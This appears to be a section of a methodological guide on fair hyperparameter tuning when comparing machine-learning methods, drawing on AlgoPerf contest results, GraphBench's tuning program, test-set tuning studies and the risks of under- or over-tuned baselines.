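Giving each method the same number of trials favours methods with fewer settings. Sixty trials could cover nearly eight values of each of two settings in a full grid, but only about two values of each of six. Giving each method the same total computation favours methods that need less computation per trial, which is appropriate if the comparison is meant for people with fixed computing time. Tuning each method until its score stops improving comes closest to comparing the methods at their best, but it takes the most computation, and a score that has levelled off may still rise later.

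A fair sweep also needs to specify how it measures computation. Ranganath points out that an optimizer can look efficient when measured by tokens but inefficient when measured by running time or memory. For example, an optimizer that saves memory might allow larger batches but need more tokens to reach the same loss.

Under-tuning inflates a reported gain only when it affects the baseline. Researchers who claim that a new method is better should therefore give the baseline at least as much computation as the new method, and keep tuning it until further trials improve the score by less than the run-to-run noise. If they can't do that, they should state the compute budget at which their conclusion holds.

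The 2026 AlgoPerf experiments show how much the winner can depend on this choice. Kasimbeg and colleagues scored each setting's speed as the time allowed for a task divided by the time the optimizer needed. If a run didn't reach the target within the limit, they estimated its finishing time and scored it zero if that estimate was more than twice the allowed time. The table shows averages over the nine tasks.

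| Optimizer | Settings to tune | Trials with an average speed of 0.2 or less | Best speed with one setting for all tasks | Best speed with a setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, was the fastest when all nine tasks shared one setting, but Muon was clearly the fastest when each task had its own setting. With a budget of five trials or fewer, the best choice was DiLoCo, which adds a second, slower loop of updates around AdamW.

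Kasimbeg and colleagues note that a limited tuning budget does more harm to optimizers with more hyperparameters. But the number of hyperparameters doesn't explain everything. NAdamW had one fewer than DiLoCo, yet 70% of its trials did badly, compared with 1% of DiLoCo's. The search ranges probably contributed, since a wider range contains more bad values.

People who develop tuning programs must also decide what counts as an equal budget. *Best Practices* suggests comparing a new program with random search given two, four and ten times the new program's budget. Random search is easy to spread over several machines, so if a new program only matches random search with twice the trials, running random search on two machines would work just as well.

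### AlgoPerf's tuning rules

AlgoPerf's first contest had separate rules for people who can run several trials at once and people who can't. Under the first set, called "external tuning", each entrant supplied one set of hyperparameter ranges for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from those ranges, spread more evenly than random draws would be, and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median time.

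Under the "self-tuning" rules, each entry got a single run per task, again repeated five times. It could try different settings during that run, but the time this took counted towards the result. The time limit was three times as long as under external tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that whenever the winner reached a target, it did so within the external-tuning limit. The 2026 version cut the self-tuning limit to 1.5 times the external-tuning limit.

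The contest organisers tuned a separate, hard-to-beat baseline for each set of rules. Only one self-tuning entry beat its baseline, training about 8% faster on average. The winner under external tuning, a matrix-based optimizer called Distributed Shampoo, was about 28% faster than its baseline. Distributed Shampoo and its baseline had the same number of trials, so more trials in the contest can't explain that gain.

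The organisers can't count the work that entrants did beforehand. Because the tasks were public, a team could spend months finding ranges that suited them. To discourage this, the organisers also ran each entry on modified versions of some tasks, such as one with a different activation function. An entry that failed on the modified version got no credit for the original task.

Scoring one external-tuning entry in the contest took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so few research groups could copy its rules in full. Groups could still follow the rules that need no extra compute, such as stating the search ranges in advance and using the same number of trials for every method.

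Two results from the 2026 version show why readers need to see the chosen values. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW. It was set to phase in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps long, so the average had almost no influence. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the long-term average, came 12th of 13. Without the settings, readers would have credited the long-term average with a result that came from tuning AdamW.

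In the second case, two versions of Muon scored 0.285 and 0.423. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time to explain the difference. Moving to another software framework added 0.012, dividing the work better between GPUs added 0.017, and changing the hyperparameters added 0.109. The hyperparameters therefore accounted for almost four-fifths of the improvement. This split depends somewhat on the order of the changes, since undoing the better division of work at the end lowered the score by 0.040 rather than 0.017.

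### GraphBench and tuning on short runs

*GraphBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for graph learning, includes a shared program for tuning baselines. It searches the same ranges for each network, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.05, dropout from 0 to 0.5, and 4 to 10 layers. After the first trials, the program fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to suggest settings that are likely to score well or are very different from those already tried.

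To save computation, the program first runs each of the 60 trials in a search for 1,000 training steps, then continues only the most promising settings to 100,000.

For example, a sweep could train 81 settings for 1,000 steps each, then the best 27 for 3,000 steps, the best nine for 9,000, the best three for 27,000 and the best one for 81,000. Each round takes 81,000 steps, for a total of 405,000. Training all 81 settings for 81,000 steps would take about 16 times as many. The sweep may drop a setting that starts slowly but finishes well, so the method behind GraphBench's program repeats the process with longer minimum runs.

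Even so, the developers couldn't tune everything. They tuned all the baselines on the datasets about SAT, a logic problem, but not on the others. One of the untuned tasks is to predict the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. On this task, the graph transformer used the same learning rate, 0.001, as GIN, a simple message-passing network. On one group of large random graphs, the transformer's average error was 9.6, with a standard deviation of 15.3, compared with 0.35 for GIN.

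An error can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large suggests that at least one run failed badly. The developers suspect training difficulties. A new method might beat this transformer only because the transformer was trained with a bad learning rate.

The tuned baselines may have room to improve as well. For GCN, the search chose the same settings, to six digits, on six of the 12 tasks of predicting a SAT solver's runtime. This would be unlikely if the search had converged on the best values for each task. The settings more likely came from a shared list of starting candidates, and more trials might have found better ones.

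### Tuning on small models

When even one full-sized run is expensive, researchers can tune small models and extrapolate. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.008 for a model with 25 million parameters, 0.004 with 100 million and 0.002 with 400 million. The best rate halves each time the model becomes four times as large, so the prediction for 1.6 billion parameters is 0.001.

To test the prediction, researchers can also run the large model at 0.0005 and 0.002. If either does better than 0.001, the trend does not hold for the large model. Researchers need to check this for both methods, since a trend that holds for the baseline may not hold for the new method.

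BM25 doesn't need such shortcuts because each run takes little compute. Shrinking the document collection to save time could even make the results misleading, since it would change the IDFs and possibly the average document length.

### Looking up the best published score

Another substitute that takes little compute is to check whether someone else got a better score from the same baseline. Ritzert built his leaderboard of graph-learning results partly for this purpose. Each paper has a page that shows its results alongside the top three known scores for the dataset, plus results for a GCN and an MLP if the paper left them out.

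Published scores for the same method may come from different test conditions. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) gives examples from methods that combine language models with graphs. On the same split of the PubMed dataset, one paper reported 95.03% for LLaGA and another reported 90.34%. For GraphGPT, two papers reported 94.23% and 81.76%. The papers may have used different input features, so the gaps of 4.7 and 12.5 points don't prove that anyone tuned badly.

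A published score is therefore most useful as a warning. *Big Claims, Small Margins* also describes a paper that reported 48.42% for a GCN on the Cora dataset, where a standard GCN with the same number of labels had reached 81.5%. The features differed, and other conditions may have too, but researchers who see a gap of 33 points should check their settings and code. If their baseline still falls well short of the published score, they can report both scores and explain the difference.

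### Tuning every method on the test set

Sometimes the best published scores come from tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues studied what happens when everyone does this. They list well-known image and language models whose developers chose settings on the same data they used for the final score, often because the official test labels were secret.

In one study, researchers used five benchmarks with eight models each. In every run, they split the data afresh, trained a model with each of 30 random settings, and picked the setting with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They then compared the two on the test set. With 30 runs for each model, they trained 36,000 models.

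| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation, in points | Models that overtook another if only they were test-tuned | Models that swapped places if all were test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | one pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | one pair |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | none |
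| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 509 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | none |

The inflation was generally larger on benchmarks with fewer test examples, as one would expect if it comes from luck. It was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark. It also disappeared on 2,000 new images similar to CIFAR-10, where the test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%.

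When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the top model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. Only two pairs of models swapped places, and they had been just 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the noise. The ranking otherwise held because all the models' scores rose by similar amounts.

Tuning only one model on the test set is much more harmful than tuning both on it. On RTE, RoBERTa beat DeBERTa by 73.62% to 73.08% when both were tuned on the validation set, and by 74.88% to 74.65% when both were tuned on the test set. But if only DeBERTa had been tuned on the test set, it would have appeared to win by 74.65% to 73.62%. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models could overtake another in this way.

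Fregonara and colleagues suggest that a researcher who has to compare a new method with results tuned on the test set could tune the new method the same way and report having done so. That seems reasonable if both sides were tuned over a similar number of settings, as all the models in the experiment were. However, the experiment used only random search, and tuning programs that learn from earlier test scores could inflate the results more.

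### Over-tuned baselines

A researcher who wants to discredit a new method can misuse tuning to favor the baseline. Suppose the new method scores 75 and the baseline 74.5, each at its best settings. A critic runs the new method at settings from another dataset and gets 72, then tries hundreds of settings for the baseline on the test set and gets 75.5, one point of which is luck. The new method now seems 3.5 points worse, although it is half a point better. In the identity for the reported gain, this is −3.5 = 0.5 − 1 − 3, where the baseline's point of luck counts as a negative shortfall.

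Extra tuning of a baseline doesn't by itself make a comparison unfair. If the critic chooses settings on validation data and scores them on fresh test data, more trials only bring the baseline closer to its best performance. The comparison becomes unfair when the new method doesn't get the same treatment, or when the critic adds components to the baseline but keeps its old name.

Critics can also under-tune the new method by accident, as Kharazmi and colleagues did when they ran the diversification method xQuAD at the same λ on every baseline. Critics are as likely as inventors to know one method better than the other. The AlgoPerf contest reduces this problem by letting entrants choose the search ranges for their own methods, while the organisers tune the baseline. Outside such a contest, a critic can ask the new method's developers for suitable ranges before running the sweep.
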